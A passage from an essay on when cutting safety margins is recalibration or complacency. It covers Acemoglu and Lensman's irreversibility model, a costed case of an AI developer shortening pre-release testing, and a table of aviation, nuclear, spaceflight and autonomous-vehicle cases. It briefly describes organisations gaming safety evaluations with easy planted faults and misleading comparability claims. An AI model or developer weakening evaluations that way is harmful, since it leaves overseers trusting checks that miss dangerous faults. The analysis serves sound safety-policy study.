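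Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider harm that people may be unable to reverse. They imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may have a disastrous flaw that comes to light at an unpredictable time. When it does, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become. From society's point of view, a sector should adopt it when

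gain now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the probability that the flaw exists, λ the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it does, and η the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

As years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology has a flaw, μ, falls. The sectors that would suffer least from a disaster should therefore adopt first, and adoption should usually speed up later. In one example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, which would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors would be stuck with the technology. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, by which time μ has fallen to about 3 per cent. If it raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The faster technology deserves more caution because its potential damage also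 grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-term benefit.

The formula also shows the value of being able to go back. Halving η helps as much as halving μ, and in the example, bringing μ down from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 16 disaster-free years. A working restoration rule could therefore help more than a long clean record. If every sector could switch back immediately, there would be no reason to wait once the new technology was better.

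Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If some faults appear only in use, people learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trials in a few sectors may then be worthwhile. They also stress that the model's parameters are highly uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts.

### A decision on the 40 releases

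The AI developer with 40 clean releases wants to cut its six-week test to two weeks. Suppose each week of testing costs $1 million, including $750,000 from the delay and the rest for the testers' work, and a serious incident would cost $100 million. The four weeks it wants to cut are then worth their $4 million cost if they prevent a serious incident in more than 4 per cent of releases.

The record can't show whether recalibration is justified or complacent. With no recorded failures in 40 models, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2 per cent. In a drill, staff notice only 8 of 10 planted incidents, and allowing for missed failures at that rate raises the bound to about 9 per cent. Only 12 of the 40 models closely resemble the next ones, and counting only those 12, with the same allowance, raises it to about 28 per cent.

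The testers' log is more useful because it shows three dangerous faults, all found in weeks three and four. Without those two weeks, the company could expect to lose about $7.5 million per release to save $2 million, so it should keep them.

Testing in weeks five and six has found no faults in 12 comparable releases. An assessor expects faults to become rarer as testing continues, so she starts by estimating that these weeks will find a fault in 1 in 25 releases, about half the rate for weeks three and four. She gives that estimate the weight of 25 releases, so the 12 releases lower it to 1 in 37. Dropping the two weeks would save $2 million but cost an expected $2.7 million, so the evidence does not yet support dropping them.

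But the company could release each model after four weeks, finish the last two weeks of testing while people were using it, and withdraw it if the testers found a dangerous fault. Suppose a model is normally in use for 26 weeks and an incident is equally likely at any time. Two weeks of exposure then carry one-thirteenth of the usual expected loss, or about $0.2 million per release, compared with $1.5 million saved by avoiding the delay. Even with a reserve of 4 for unknown risks, the expected loss is only about $1 million.

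The company should not release after two weeks and then finish the tests, because it is working with new technology under commercial pressure. By the same calculation, leaving the faults from weeks three and four in use for two weeks would save another $1.5 million and cost about $0.6 million, but with a reserve of 4 the cost rises to $2.9 million.

The company should therefore reject the two-week test and keep testing for six weeks, but allow release after four. An outside evaluator should decide which releases are comparable and choose the planted incidents for future drills. If the testers find a dangerous fault in week five or six of testing the next model, the company should wait the full six weeks for about the next 14 comparable releases, because the assessor's estimate would take that long to fall far enough again. Early release should not apply to models the company cannot withdraw,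 such as those whose weights it publishes, or to any model that might do catastrophic harm within days.

### The real cases compared

The table applies the questions to the main cases. "Complacency" here means that the evidence did not support cutting the safety margin, whatever the people involved were thinking.

| Case | Best evidence for the cut | Weakest point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer airline overhauls | Failure rates at each age | Does not cover parts whose first failure would be fatal | Recalibration |
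| Twin-engine flights far from land | Engine shutdown rates, with a limit for each step | One fault can stop both engines | Recalibration, with some margin later restored |
| Fewer containment leak tests | Industry-wide test results and a risk calculation | Too few tests now to reveal a change quickly | Probably recalibration |
| Delayed inspection at Davis-Besse | Years of normal running | No direct examination of the steel | Complacency |
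| Flying the Shuttle with damaged seals | Safe returns | Bad news did not raise the margin | Complacency |
| Reusing Ariane 4's software without a full test | A clean record on Ariane 4 | Different trajectory | Complacency |
| One person in Uber's test cars | A display that let the operator log data | Frequent interventions and few checks on attention | Complacency |
| Waymo's removal of supervisors | Tests, simulations and hazard analysis | The company judged its own case | Supported by later injury data; unsettled for deaths |
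| AI hacking tests before July 2026 | No known incidents | Staff could easily miss an incident | Mostly not a cut; the margin did not grow with the danger |

### Gaming, competition and hindsight

An organisation that knows the questions can prepare flattering answers. It can run tests with planted faults that are easy to spot, or claim that an old version is comparable to the current one. Letting an outsider make these choices helps, as does publishing the data and methods, which the NRC expects for decisions under its guide. But an outsider with too little time or expertise can still miss a misleading answer. An unfavourable answer is usually more informative than a favourable one, because an organisation has little reason to fake it.

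A company may also say that it can't wait while its competitors go ahead. This can be true, and one company's restraint may achieve little. If one of five equally risky developers halves its risk, the total falls by 10 per cent, and by less if its customers move to less careful rivals. In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman, firms adopt a dangerous technology too quickly when they bear only part of the harm it causes. They propose taxes on its use, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Where no such rule exists, a company that cuts a safety margin to keep up should say openly that it is accepting more risk.

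Small cuts can also add up. Suppose a nuclear plant has a core-damage risk of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and each year it makes a change that adds 9 in 10 million. Every change falls within the lowest band of the NRC's table, but after 40 years the plant's risk has risen by 72 per cent. The NRC therefore asks plants to track the combined effect of their changes. Other organisations can do the same by comparing each proposal with the original margin instead of last year's. They also need to keep the means of reversing a cut, because a company that has dismissed its testers can't bring back a six-week test overnight, even if its restoration rule requires it.

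Hindsight is the hardest objection to answer. The verdicts in the table come after the outcomes, and the questions themselves draw on well-known failures, so those failures are bound to do badly. Some of the evidence was available at the time, including the damaged seals and the frequency of interventions in Uber's cars. But nine selected cases can't show how well the questions predict accidents. To find out, researchers would need to score cuts when organisations make them and then wait. If 1 in 50 cuts with bad answers led to a serious accident, compared with 1 in 200 with good answers, researchers who followed 400 of each would expect eight accidents in the first group and two in the second. They would probably need to follow even more cuts to be confident of the difference.
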